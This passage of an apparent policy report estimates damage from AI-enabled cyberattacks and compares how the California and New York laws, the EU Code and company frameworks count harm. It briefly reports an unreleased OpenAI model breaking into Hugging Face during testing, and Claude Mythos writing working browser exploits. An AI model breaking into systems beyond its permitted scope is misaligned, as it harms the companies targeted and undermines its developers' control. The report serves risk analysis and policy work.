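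Russia released NotPetya, malware that permanently destroyed data. About three-quarters of its roughly 660,000 infections were in Ukraine, the intended target, but it also spread to multinational companies with offices there. The shipping company Maersk almost lost all its data, but one crucial backup in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline shortly before the attack.

Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry did about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, but published figures vary widely. Their NotPetya estimate relies mainly on a study by Crosignani and colleagues, who found that eight companies outside Ukraine lost $1.8 billion directly and that companies further down their supply chains lost another $7.3 billion in revenue. The total could be too high, because rival firms may have gained some of the lost sales, or too low, because it leaves out Ukrainian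 companies. Scaling up a Ukrainian minister's estimate of the national cost gives only $2.6 billion worldwide, while a RAND study cited by Johansmeyer gives a range of $3 billion to $57 billion.

Halstead and Righetti consider any estimate of WannaCry's cost from $1 billion to $4 billion credible. The lower figure comes from extrapolating the costs to English hospitals, and the upper one from assuming that each infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection, about $17,000. Johansmeyer uses $4 billion, before adjusting for inflation, and Atlas Magazine's *Cyber-attacks, a worrisome risk for insurers and reinsurers* gives $4 billion to $8 billion.

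### How bad a worm could be

Both attacks could have done far more damage. WannaCry's authors had left in the kill switch, apparently by mistake, and NotPetya's were aiming at one country. Halstead and Righetti tried several ways of estimating the worst that similar worms could have done in 2017:

| Method | Estimated damage |
|---|---|
| WannaCry keeps spreading at the same rate for 2 to 13 more hours | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion |
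| NotPetya costs the whole world the share of GDP that a minister said it cost Ukraine (0.5%) | $408 billion |
| NotPetya destroys the share of the world's computers that an official said it destroyed in Ukraine (5%) | $25 billion |
| Insurance scenarios of a global ransomware worm | $85 billion to $193 billion |

The third figure seems to contain an error. Five per cent of two billion computers is 100 million, and replacing them at the assumed $500 each would cost $50 billion, not counting lost business.

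The insurance scenarios come from the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Bashe attack* (2019). In the mildest scenario, a worm encrypts about 30 million computers at 250,000 companies. Ransoms account for only $1 billion of the $85 billion in damage. The rest is $8 billion in cleanup, $50 billion in lost production and consumption, and $26 billion in indirect damage that spreads through trade between firms.

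Halstead and Righetti settle on an estimate of about $100 billion in damage. They doubt the higher figures because defenders would disconnect and repair computers as a worm spread, and because damage doesn't rise in proportion to infections. A company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have to stop work, so losing the rest does less additional damage. Security has also improved since 2017, and they treat $150 billion as a rough upper limit for a worm today.

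### What AI could add

In Halstead and Righetti's model, as in Righetti's model of an epidemic, AI does most of its harm by increasing the number of people who could cause a catastrophe. The hardest part of making a worm like WannaCry is developing the exploit, the code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Halstead and Righetti think the leading states can almost certainly develop a powerful enough exploit and build a worm around it, but they give well-organised criminal groups only a 0.1–5% chance of doing so and individual hackers almost none.

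The model divides attackers into five classes by skill and resources. For each class, it multiplies the chance that its members are able to launch such a worm in a given year by the chance that at least one would be willing to. It then calculates the chance of at least one attack from any class and multiplies that by the damage from an attack. If each class independently had a 5% chance of attacking, for example, the chance of at least one attack would be about 23%. The model covers only the first major attack of the year, because that attack might lead to better defences or inspire imitators.

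There is more evidence about people's willingness to launch large cyberattacks than about their willingness to cause pandemics. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms, some of which infected tens of millions of computers. Halstead and Righetti infer that many people would do so again if they could. However, when hacking tools were leaked in 2017, only states used them for major worms, although thousands of other hackers could have downloaded them. Some of those hackers may have lacked the skill, and most potential victims had probably installed the fix within about three months.

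To estimate uplift, Halstead and Righetti imagine a study finding that AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop such an exploit in three months of full-time work. They assume that the AI has open weights and no safeguards. In their model, this adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm.

They also ran a small survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. In mid-2025, 13 superforecasters and 8 cybersecurity experts took part. A second wave that winter had 17 participants, only 4 of them experts. Halstead and Righetti chose the experts partly for their availability, so they may not represent the field. Participants read a 16-page summary of the research that left out the authors' own estimates, which should have reduced the risk of anchoring. Their median answers for 2026 were:

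| | Experts, without → with the AI advance | Superforecasters, without → with the AI advance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm that does at least $10 billion of damage | about 12% → 41% | about 5% → 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms | $15 billion → $67 billion | $10 billion → $33 billion |

Both groups thought the AI advance would roughly triple the chance of a $10 billion worm. But Halstead and Righetti consider the groups' $10 billion and $15 billion starting points implausible. Since 2009, only WannaCry and NotPetya have done $1 billion or more of damage by destroying or encrypting data, which suggests an average of around $1 billion a year. Very small probabilities of enormous losses may explain part of the excess. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which alone adds $1 billion to $10 billion a year to expected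 damage. Such losses would, however, far exceed the $150 billion that Halstead and Righetti treat as a rough upper limit.

The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031 or 2032, and the median superforecaster in 2029 or 2030 (the report gives both dates for each group). They made these forecasts before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, which wrote working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser 181 times. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. Halstead and Righetti wrote in July 2026 that the forecasts "now appear conservative". They did not think AI had reached the level in their scenario, because the public had no access to a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. But they found it hard to rule out that an open-weight version would reach it.

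AI can also help defenders find and fix flaws. Halstead and Righetti expect a new model to raise the risk for two weeks to three months after its release, because AI speeds up writing exploits and fixes more than it speeds up installing the fixes on users' computers. The effect after that is unclear, since developers could use the same AI to remove flaws before they sell a program. The median participant thought keeping the model's weights closed, or giving defenders a four-month head start, would reduce the risk. Participants disagreed about how much, and several doubted that four months would be enough.

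### A blackout worth $100 billion

A worm spreads by itself, so a small group could in principle do enormous damage with one, but an attack on a power grid is different. Matthew van der Merwe estimated in GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (July 2026) that $100 billion of damage would require a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week, or about $140 per person per day. Such a blackout would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a grid so far. A ten-thousandth of it would be equivalent to 250,000 people losing power for less than seven hours.

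Van der Merwe found no single technical obstacle that AI could remove to make a catastrophic cyberattack possible. The attacker would need many different skills and have to coordinate attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. Knake had likewise judged in *A Cyberattack on the U.S. Power Grid* that even a significant disruption would take months of planning, a team and substantial resources.

An attack becomes less likely to succeed completely as the number of targets it must hit grows. With 50 targets and an independent 90% chance at each, it would hit them all only about once in 200 attempts (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). A real attacker might not need every target, and disabling one might cause others to fail. Still, success against one target is much weaker evidence of success against the rest than it would be for a worm, which can use the same flaw everywhere.

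Van der Merwe concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor basis for deciding when to impose costly safeguards against such an attack. An AI system that let less skilled attackers coordinate one would probably pose more serious risks in other fields. The most capable states may already be able to carry one out, but outside a war the fear of retaliation seems to hold them back, so it is unclear how much AI would change the risk from them. Van der Merwe suggests that a $10 billion attack may be more useful for setting capability thresholds, because it looks qualitatively easier to carry out.

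Other estimates of a blackout's cost are much higher. Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout* summarises a scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's of London, in which hackers cut power to 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, D.C. The losses reach as much as $1 trillion, and Johansmeyer puts the lower end at $243 billion. About as many people lose power as in van der Merwe's scenario, but the damage is roughly two to ten times as great. The cost must therefore depend heavily on how long the power stays off and which losses the modeller counts.

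### A cumulative harm or an untested tail?

On the evidence so far, most of the harm from cyberattacks is cumulative. Catastrophes would match the $500 billion annual baseline if a $100 billion worm struck five times a year, or if a $10 trillion disaster happened once every 20 years. Johansmeyer also argues, in War on the Rocks, that cyber losses have a natural limit because the damage is usually reversible. A company can often restore its software from a copy, whereas crews have to reach and repair tens of thousands of places after a hurricane. That argument is weaker when an attack also destroys the copies, as almost happened at Maersk, or damages physical equipment.

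The historical record only loosely constrains estimates of how often $100 billion events happen. If the chance were 10% a year, the probability of 27 years without one would be about 6%, so a chance that high seems unlikely. If the chance were 5% a year, that probability would be 25%, and the record would not be surprising. Even at that rate, such events would add only $5 billion a year to expected harm, or 1% of the baseline.

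Larger events could add more, and the record provides even less evidence about them. Johansmeyer cites a Lloyd's scenario in which an attack on the global financial system costs $3.5 trillion over five years. If such an attack had a 1% chance of happening each year, it would add an average of $35 billion a year, and there would be about a three-in-four chance of seeing none in 27 years. But $3.5 trillion is about ten times the combined cost of all 24 catastrophes on Johansmeyer's list, and Johansmeyer doubts that anyone can extrapolate so far from so little data.

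The record also covers a period when few attackers could build a major worm, and most of those who could had reasons not to. In 2017 the leak briefly gave more attackers the means, and two of the most damaging cyberattacks of recent decades followed within about two months. If AI gives more attackers the means for longer, the record since 2004 will be a poor guide to future attacks.

The two sides also disagree about how much of the harm added by AI would come from catastrophes. Anterola and colleagues estimate that an open-weight AI model would add $135.8 billion a year in harm, mainly from everyday cybercrime. Halstead and Righetti's model adds $1 billion to $10 billion for worms, or about 1% to 7% of the combined total. The experts in their survey implied an increase of $52 billion, which would be 28% of the combined total. The comparison is rough because the two studies assume different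 AI abilities and their estimates may overlap. The 28% figure also relies on dollar forecasts that start from a baseline Halstead and Righetti reject, so the lower range is more credible for worms. That range leaves out blackouts and attacks on the financial system, for which neither study estimates what AI would add.

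## How severity thresholds count harm

If worms account for 1% to 7% of the harm that an open-weight model would add through cyberattacks, a rule that counts only catastrophes will leave out at least 93% of that harm. A rule that counts the yearly total will include all of it but will treat one $10 billion worm the same as a million frauds of $10,000 each.

A severity threshold can account for harm in three ways. It can apply to each incident separately, so that it is met if any one incident is large enough. It can apply to the total harm from all incidents over a period. Or it can use a capability as a sign of harm, without counting the harm itself. If an AI model can do certain things, the company developing it assumes that the model could cause a catastrophe or a large yearly total of harm, and adds safeguards.

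Whether harm reaches a severity threshold can depend on whether it is counted per incident or per year. If 200 attacks in one year each cost $900 million, they would cost $180 billion in total, but none would reach a threshold of $1 billion per incident.

### What the rules count in California, New York and Europe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It applies to companies that train "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text of the act, which defines its central term, "catastrophic risk", as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, "arising from a single incident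 involving a frontier model".

The model must also do at least one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

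Ordinary fraud falls outside this definition for two reasons. No single case costs $1 billion, and a gang that uses a model to draft its messages is supervising the model.

The second reason also excludes some catastrophes. The law applies when a model gives a person expert help with a biological virus, no matter how closely that person directs the work, but it has no matching provision for expert help with a computer worm. On a plain reading, a worm could do $10 billion of damage in one incident and still fall outside the definition if a person had directed the AI throughout. It is unclear how much direction counts as "meaningful" oversight, though a hacker who gives an AI agent a goal and leaves it running overnight has arguably not provided any.

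The law also excludes the risk from information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). A company therefore can't excuse a new model by pointing out that older foundation models already gave the same help.

A model that poses a catastrophic risk is still legal. The definition of catastrophic risk determines which risks a company must address in writing. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The framework must include capability thresholds, which the companies choose themselves. If a catastrophic risk causes actual harm, the developer must report it within 15 days.

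The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis prepared for a hearing, calls this "a very light-touch approach" and lists the ways lawmakers narrowed the bill to answer its opponents. For example, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and stopped counting a fall in share value as damage. An attack that destroyed $400 million of equipment and took $5 billion off the victim's market value would therefore count as $400 million in damage.

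New York's RAISE Act will count harm in the same way once its amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, explains that the amendment replaced the act's original definition of harm with "catastrophic risk" and revised the wording to specify a single incident. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion, list of conduct and exclusion of share values. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

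Neither state specifies how likely a risk must be to count as "material". This omission matters little for frauds, which are certain to happen, but it could decide whether the law applies to a catastrophe with a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), sets no figures for deaths or damage. Companies that sign it agree to assess several systemic risks, including "risks from enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems". A model can create such a risk by making it significantly easier for malicious people to start attacking or significantly increasing the damage they can do. The code's examples include automated discovery of software flaws and "attack scaling".

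"Large-scale" could describe one attack with many victims or many attacks that add up. The word "sophisticated" suggests a single attack, since phishing needs little sophistication, but lower barriers to entry and "attack scaling" suggest many. The Code's general account of systemic risk also covers both kinds of harm. The contributing features it lists include growth with a model's reach, which fits fraud, and the power of "a small number of actors or events" to do disproportionate harm, which fits an epidemic. A risk can be systemic without having either feature.

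Companies must also look for systemic risks beyond those the Code specifies, and the examples it gives them to consider include "economic security". A company could therefore treat mass fraud as a systemic risk even if it decided that fraud was not a sophisticated cyberattack. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so another could leave fraud out.

### When is an incident single?

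The California and New York laws do not define "incident". Researchers have had the same difficulty deciding whether to count the attacks of 11 September 2001 as one event or three.

An incident could be defined as a single act, everything one group does under one plan, or everything with the same technical cause. The table shows how many incidents would be counted under each definition in four cases.

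| Case | One act | One group's plan | One technical cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gang defrauds 10,000 people | 10,000 | 1 | 1 if the frauds all depend on one tool, otherwise up to 10,000 |
| Forty gangs use one exploit against 2,000 firms | 2,000 | 40 | 1 |
| One group releases one worm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A thousand gangs use one AI model for a million unrelated frauds | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 if the model counts as the cause |

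Even if the gang's 10,000 frauds were counted as one incident, the losses would probably not reach $1 billion, because the average loss would have to be $100,000. At the $65,000 average in complaints to the FBI, the total would be $650 million. At the average in the 2020 survey of American adults, it would be under $10 million.

The gang's case could change if it told a set of AI agents to find victims, win their trust and collect the money, and then left them unsupervised. Both states' lists of conduct include theft "by false pretense", so the agents' fraud would meet the requirement of listed conduct without human oversight. One continuous operation by one set of agents also looks more like a single incident than 10,000 telephone calls do. AI could therefore turn harm that used to be plainly cumulative into harm that the laws might count as a whole.

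The shared exploit is harder to classify. If each of the 2,000 firms lost $1 million, the total would be $2 billion, but each gang would be responsible for only $50 million. The losses cross the threshold only if all the break-ins count as one incident. A good reason to group them is that losses with a common cause tend to arrive together, which makes them hard for insurers to absorb. But each gang made its own decision to attack, and a firm that lost money ten months after a fix became available could have prevented the loss, so there is also a good case for counting the break-ins separately.

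The wording of the laws allows both views, since it ties the incident to something the model does. If a model found the flaw and wrote the exploit without supervision, that might be the incident, with the 2,000 break-ins as its results, though a court would first have to accept that writing an exploit is a cyberattack. If each gang had its own copy of the model carry out its break-ins, it would be more natural to count at least 40 incidents.

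A worm is one incident under any definition, but it can be hard to say how much of its damage should count toward the legal threshold. The laws count damage to property and loss of property, and lost sales may be neither. NotPetya's documented cost falls from $9.1 billion to $1.8 billion if revenue lost by companies further down the supply chain is excluded, which is still over the threshold. A similar deduction could easily bring WannaCry's cost of $1 billion to $4 billion below the threshold.

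The million unrelated frauds have only the model in common. If that were enough to make them a single incident, all the harm ever done with a popular model would be one incident, and the word "single" would exclude nothing. Courts are reluctant to interpret a law in a way that gives one of its words no effect, so these frauds are almost certainly separate incidents.

The case would be harder if the company itself made a mistake. A software update might accidentally switch off a model's fraud filter for a week, letting criminals who have never met steal $1.2 billion before anyone notices. The company would surely call this an incident, because it has a start, an end and a cause that engineers can fix. But the thefts would still be unrelated to one another, and most of the thieves would probably have been supervising the model.

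The same test applies to deaths. Twenty separate ricin attacks that killed five people each would kill 100 in total, twice the laws' threshold, but each attack would fall far below it.

The single-incident test has a practical advantage when a law requires reports. A deadline of 15 days or 72 hours has to start from a specific moment, and a yearly total doesn't provide one. A developer can investigate its model's part in one worm but not in a million frauds. This argument is much weaker for the frameworks that companies write in advance, because those depend on forecasts whichever way the harm is counted. California and New York use the same definition for reports and frameworks.

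### What a yearly total has to specify

A rule that adds up harm must specify the period it covers. Anterola and colleagues' estimate of $67.9 billion a year for a Mythos-level public service is equivalent to about $34 billion over six months. A threshold of $50 billion would therefore rule out the model if the period were a year, but allow it if the period were six months.

In an appendix to GovAI's worm study, Halstead and Righetti argue that AI companies should count expected costs over about 6 to 12 months when they set capability thresholds for misuse. One reason is competition from open-weight models, which they estimate are about six months behind the best closed ones. Once an open-weight model can do what a closed model does, criminals can switch to it, and the closed model's safeguards prevent much less.

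Their other reason is that many regulations apply only above a certain amount of training compute, such as the 10²⁶ operations in SB 53, while better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year. A year from now, developers could match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today with between 1.7 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵, and the rules would not apply to the new model. Computing also becomes 1.6 to 2.9 times cheaper each year. Together, the two trends cut the cost of matching today's model by a factor of 3 to 17 in a year, so more developers can afford to do it, including some in countries without such rules.

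The argument is sound, but it assumes that someone will release an equally capable model without safeguards. If developers of open-weight models held back or removed dangerous abilities, a closed model's safeguards would matter for longer, so the period over which harm is counted should be longer too. There is also a risk that every company reasons this way and counts only the first few months of harm, on the grounds that the others would soon cause the rest. Nobody would then count the later harm.

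A short period also works better for some crimes than for others. A fraud can pay within days. In Righetti's model of an epidemic, most of the graduates' chance of making the virus comes from those who would work for six months or more, and the deaths could continue for three years after that. A six-month total that counted only deaths within the six months would be close to zero for almost any biological attack. The rule would work better if it counted all the harm from attempts that begin within the period, however long that harm takes to appear.

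The rule also has to specify whether it counts expected or recorded harm. Programme A's frauds and Programme B's rare catastrophe have the same expected cost, $10 billion a year, but Programme B almost never has any losses to record. A regulator who waited for recorded losses could never act on Programme B before the catastrophe. Using expected harm would let the regulator act earlier, but on estimates that might be wrong by a factor of ten.

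The rule must also state whose harm it adds up. Suppose that ten companies each offer five models, and that each model adds $0.9 billion a year:

one model: $0.9 billion

one company: 5 × $0.9 billion = $4.5 billion

all ten companies: 10 × $4.5 billion = $45 billion

Every model passes a limit of $1 billion per model, but every company fails if the same limit applies per company. A limit on the total harm from all AI would best match what the public suffers, but no company could tell in advance whether it was complying, because the total would also depend on its competitors.

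These figures also assume that the models' effects add up, which they may not. If two equally capable models would each add $10 billion of fraud on their own, and the same criminals would use whichever was available, the two together might still add only $10 billion. Regulators would count $20 billion if they compared each model with a world that had neither, and nothing if they compared each with a world that already had the other. They could avoid both errors by dividing the total according to how much criminals use each model, but that would require data that companies don't currently share and may not have.

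When a company assesses a model's systemic risks under the EU Code, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced, those with few or no safeguards and those in wide use. A company therefore can't split a model into versions and judge each separately. The Code has no similar rule for adding up risks across different models or companies.

### Company thresholds

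OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI explains that it chose a high bar so that the gravest risks would get enough attention, and that its other safety work deals with smaller harms.

This definition doesn't specify a time period or a number of incidents, so $200 billion of fraud would seem to meet it. But OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk passes five tests, one of which requires the harm to be "instantaneous or irremediable". People must feel the severe harm immediately, or there must be no feasible way to remedy it. Fraud that builds up over a year appears to fail this test. Each victim feels the loss at once, but the total becomes severe only gradually, and banks and police have time to respond.

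The harm must also be "net new", meaning that the same kind of attacker couldn't have caused it at the same scale and cost with the tools of about 2021. Like the baseline in SB 53, this one stays fixed as AI improves, so it doesn't count in a new model's favour that older models already gave the same help.

The capability thresholds are harder to classify. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's concern at this level is that criminals could greatly increase "the volume of existing cyberattacks". A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. The concern here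 is that one attacker could cause a catastrophe alone. The High level therefore addresses accumulated harm and the Critical level a single disaster, although the test of immediacy fits only the Critical level.

OpenAI's other threshold is in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote in 2026 to meet its legal obligations in California and the EU. The threshold includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage or losses from a single incident. The framework's description of cyber risk follows the EU Code almost word for word. OpenAI acknowledges that this framework and the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently, because it intends the latter to go beyond what the law requires in some respects.

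The dollar figures in the two documents differ by a factor of at least 200, but the capability levels are nearly identical. Tier 2 for cyber in the legal framework closely matches High, and Tier 3 matches Critical. If capability levels followed from how much harm a company wanted to prevent, a $1 billion threshold should have a much lower level than a $200 billion one. OpenAI seems to have defined the levels by what it could test and then attached them to both figures.

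OpenAI's lowest tier, Tier 1, includes help with attacks that use known methods, as most phishing and invoice fraud does. Less skilled attackers account for 73% of the harm that Anterola and colleagues attribute to a Mythos-level public service, so much of their yearly total could come from Tier 1 help. Safeguards for a Tier 2 model might still block some of that help if they applied to all criminal use, not just to the advanced abilities that triggered them.

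These thresholds also give financial harm little weight relative to deaths and injuries. The state laws treat 50 deaths or serious injuries as equivalent to $1 billion, or $20 million per person. OpenAI's "thousands" of people and "hundreds of billions" of dollars imply roughly $100 million per person. Righetti used $8.75 million per life, at which $1 billion equals about 114 deaths and $200 billion about 23,000. Financial harm therefore has to be several times worse than physical harm to cross the same threshold. This makes cybercrime less likely to reach the thresholds, because nearly all of its measured harm is financial.

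Other companies' policies differ in both amount and method. xAI, like the two states, uses a figure of $1 billion in damage. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" and gives no dollar figure. The words "additional" and "expected" suggest a calculation like Anterola and colleagues' formula, which subtracts the baseline and averages over possible outcomes. "At severe scale" is ambiguous, because it could mean that the total harm must be severe, in which case a great many small frauds could together qualify, or that each event must be severe, in which case no number of small frauds would count.

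Anthropic's April 2026 policy no longer has a cyber category. The company still acts on cyber risk, as its handling of Claude Mythos Preview that month showed, but without a published threshold that outsiders could check.

### GPT-5.5, Mythos Preview and Astra

Anthropic had no written cyber threshold, but in April 2026 it gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI had one and released GPT-5.5 to the public that month.

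The difference is partly due to the models' abilities, since Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the simulated network attack. OpenAI's policy also allows it to publicly release a model at the High level if the safeguards are strong enough, and OpenAI did not place GPT-5.5 at the Critical level.

Measuring harm as a yearly total would have put the two models much closer together. Anterola and colleagues estimate the yearly harm from a public service at $67.9 billion for Mythos Preview and $55.9 billion for GPT-5.5. Both figures are more than 50 times a limit of $1 billion, and safety filters would not have changed that. If the assumptions behind the figures hold, vetting users brings Mythos Preview below the limit, so Anthropic's decision met it and OpenAI's did not.

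A single-incident test would have required different evidence, because the simulated attack targeted one company, and an attack on one company seldom costs close to $1 billion. To judge the chance of an incident above $1 billion, evaluators would want to know whether either model could write an exploit powerful enough for a worm. Mythos Preview's 181 working exploits for Firefox are more relevant to that question than its success on the simulated network.

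OpenAI has since faced a decision much like Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reported early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

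On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so, but still planned a broad release. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that only a small group of testers would be able to use the model's full power. This plan combines the two approaches of April by giving the public a restricted version and a few testers a stronger one. The two versions would still count as one model under the EU Code's definition.

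OpenAI's stated reason was that Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That definition did not include a yearly total or a count of possible victims. A company can apply a capability threshold before anyone has been harmed and without agreeing on a baseline, but the same result can accompany very different amounts of harm, depending on who gets access and what they want.

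OpenAI may soon change its thresholds. Constantin reports that the company is rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dates from December 2023, because it no longer fits the systems that OpenAI builds. One cause was Astra, and the other was an incident during testing in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under SB 53, an AI system that breaks into another company's computers unsupervised meets the condition about conduct, but the incident counts as a catastrophe only if it also causes mass casualties or more than $1 billion of damage.

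### Programmes A and B under each rule

The table applies these rules to the two invented programmes. It assumes that one AI model adds all of the harm and, for the state laws, that the model does something those laws list.

| Rule | Programme A: a million $10,000 frauds every year | Programme B: a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a $10 trillion event |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act: more than $1 billion from a single incident | Not crossed; each fraud is 1/100,000 of the threshold | Crossed, if a yearly chance of 0.1% is "material" |
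| EU Code: large-scale sophisticated cyberattacks | Unclear; large in total, but not sophisticated | Crossed, if the event is a sophisticated cyberattack |
| OpenAI's severe harm: hundreds of billions of dollars, instantaneous or irremediable | Not crossed; it would take 20 years to reach $200 billion | Crossed, if the harm is immediate or beyond remedy |
| OpenAI's High and Critical levels | Depends on what the model can do, not on the losses | Depends on what the model can do, not on the losses |
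| xAI: $1 billion in damage | Crossed only if the frauds count together | Crossed by the event, if it is likely enough to count |
| Google DeepMind, if the total must be severe | $10 billion a year counts | $10 billion a year counts |
| Google DeepMind, if each event must be severe | Nothing counts | $10 billion a year counts |
| Anthropic: no cyber category | No cyber threshold to cross | No cyber threshold to cross |
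| Expected harm above $1 billion a year | Crossed ten times over | Crossed ten times over |
| Expected harm above $100 billion a year | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Recorded harm above $1 billion in a year | Crossed every year | Not crossed in 999 years out of 1,000 |

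## Whether one catastrophe is worse than the same harm spread out

The laws in California and New York may count Programme B but not Programme A, although each costs $10 billion a year on average. That difference makes sense if a catastrophe is worse than the same expected harm spread over many small events.

Suppose one threat kills 2,500 people every year in separate incidents, and another has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing 2.5 million people at once. Both kill 2,500 people a year on average. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) calls people catastrophe averse if they prefer the first threat, catastrophe accepting if they prefer the second, and catastrophe neutral if they are indifferent.

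One way to express these attitudes is to count a loss of d deaths as d^γ. Someone with γ = 1 is neutral. For someone with γ = 1.2, the rare disaster is about four times as bad as the yearly deaths:

0.001 × 2,500,000^1.2 ÷ 2,500^1.2 = 1,000^0.2 ≈ 4

This calculation treats each year's deaths as one loss. If the formula applies to each incident separately, a single death counts as 1, the yearly deaths add up to 2,500, and the disaster is about 19 times as bad. Anyone who wants to give catastrophes extra weight therefore has to decide what counts as one event, which the state laws leave open.

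If catastrophes do harm that modellers tend to miss, that harm belongs in the estimate. Once it is included, the two threats no longer have equal expected harm, so the missed harm doesn't show that one catastrophe is worse than the same harm spread out.

### Overwhelmed hospitals, permanent losses and missed lessons

A large event can do more harm per victim because hospitals, courts and insurers have limited capacity. Suppose a region has 100 intensive-care beds, and a disease kills 10% of the patients who get a bed and 50% of those who don't. If 1,000 people fall ill at different times of the year, about 100 die. If they all fall ill in the same week, about 460 die (10 with a bed and 450 without). *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) gives the example of Covid, whose peaks left British health services with little spare capacity.

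This is a good reason to estimate the harm from a catastrophe carefully, but not to give the estimate extra weight afterwards. Righetti's average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic comes mostly from real epidemics, in which some people died because hospitals were full. Extra weight for full hospitals would count those deaths twice. Lost trade and schooling could be added without double counting, because a death toll leaves them out.

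Limited capacity to pay also weakens a firm's incentive to prevent a catastrophe. Rheinberger and Treich point out that a firm may not have enough money to pay for a very large accident. If a company with $1 trillion in assets were fully liable for Programme B, it would expect to pay only $1 billion a year, a tenth of the expected harm, because it could never pay more than it owns. It could pay for all the harm from Programme A. This is a reason to regulate catastrophic risks more strictly in advance, even if catastrophes are no worse than the same harm spread out.

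Some losses are also permanent. If a catastrophe killed everyone, or left survivors unable to rebuild, the loss would include everything people would otherwise have gone on to do. Rheinberger and Treich cite the judge Richard Posner's estimate of the cost of human extinction in 2100. Posner multiplied 12 billion people by $28 million each and got $336 quadrillion. Other writers think even this is far too low.

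The argument that a catastrophe is worse because people can't recover from it is strong for extinction but doesn't extend to every large disaster. Europe recovered from the Black Death, and companies recovered from NotPetya. Small events can also do permanent damage to their victims, as when a fraud takes a pensioner's savings or closes a family firm. Recovery depends on what people have lost and what they have left, as well as on the total harm.

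A third argument is that society can learn from frequent harms, while the first catastrophe does its damage before anyone can respond. Suppose banks learned enough from the first year of Programme A to halve its losses from then on. Over ten years it would cost $55 billion, compared with an expected $100 billion for Programme B. This difference is real, but a ten-year calculation would include it. It also depends on whether people do learn. They may fail to notice that frauds are increasing, and they can also learn about catastrophes from near misses and laboratory trials.

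The legal scholar Cass Sunstein combines some of these concerns in a "catastrophic harm precautionary principle", which calls for special precautions against risks with catastrophic worst cases. In an example quoted by Rheinberger and Treich, Sunstein compares three environmental problems:

- a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people will die
- a 50% chance that 400 people will die
- a certainty that 200 people will die

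Sunstein would give a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths priority over a certain loss of 200 people, although both risks kill 200 people on average. Losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the US population at the time, would do society far more than a million times the harm of losing 200.

That seems right for 200 million deaths, but the severity thresholds in state law are much lower. Neither fifty deaths nor a $1 billion loss would overwhelm a country's hospitals or prevent it from recovering. These arguments support giving extra weight to the worst epidemics, but they can't explain why a $1 billion incident should count when a thousand $1 million incidents don't.

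### Weitzman's dismal theorem

All of this assumes that someone can estimate how likely the worst outcomes are. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that if nobody can, those outcomes may dominate the calculation. His main example is climate change, but the argument applies to other catastrophes where nobody can confidently put an upper limit on the damage.

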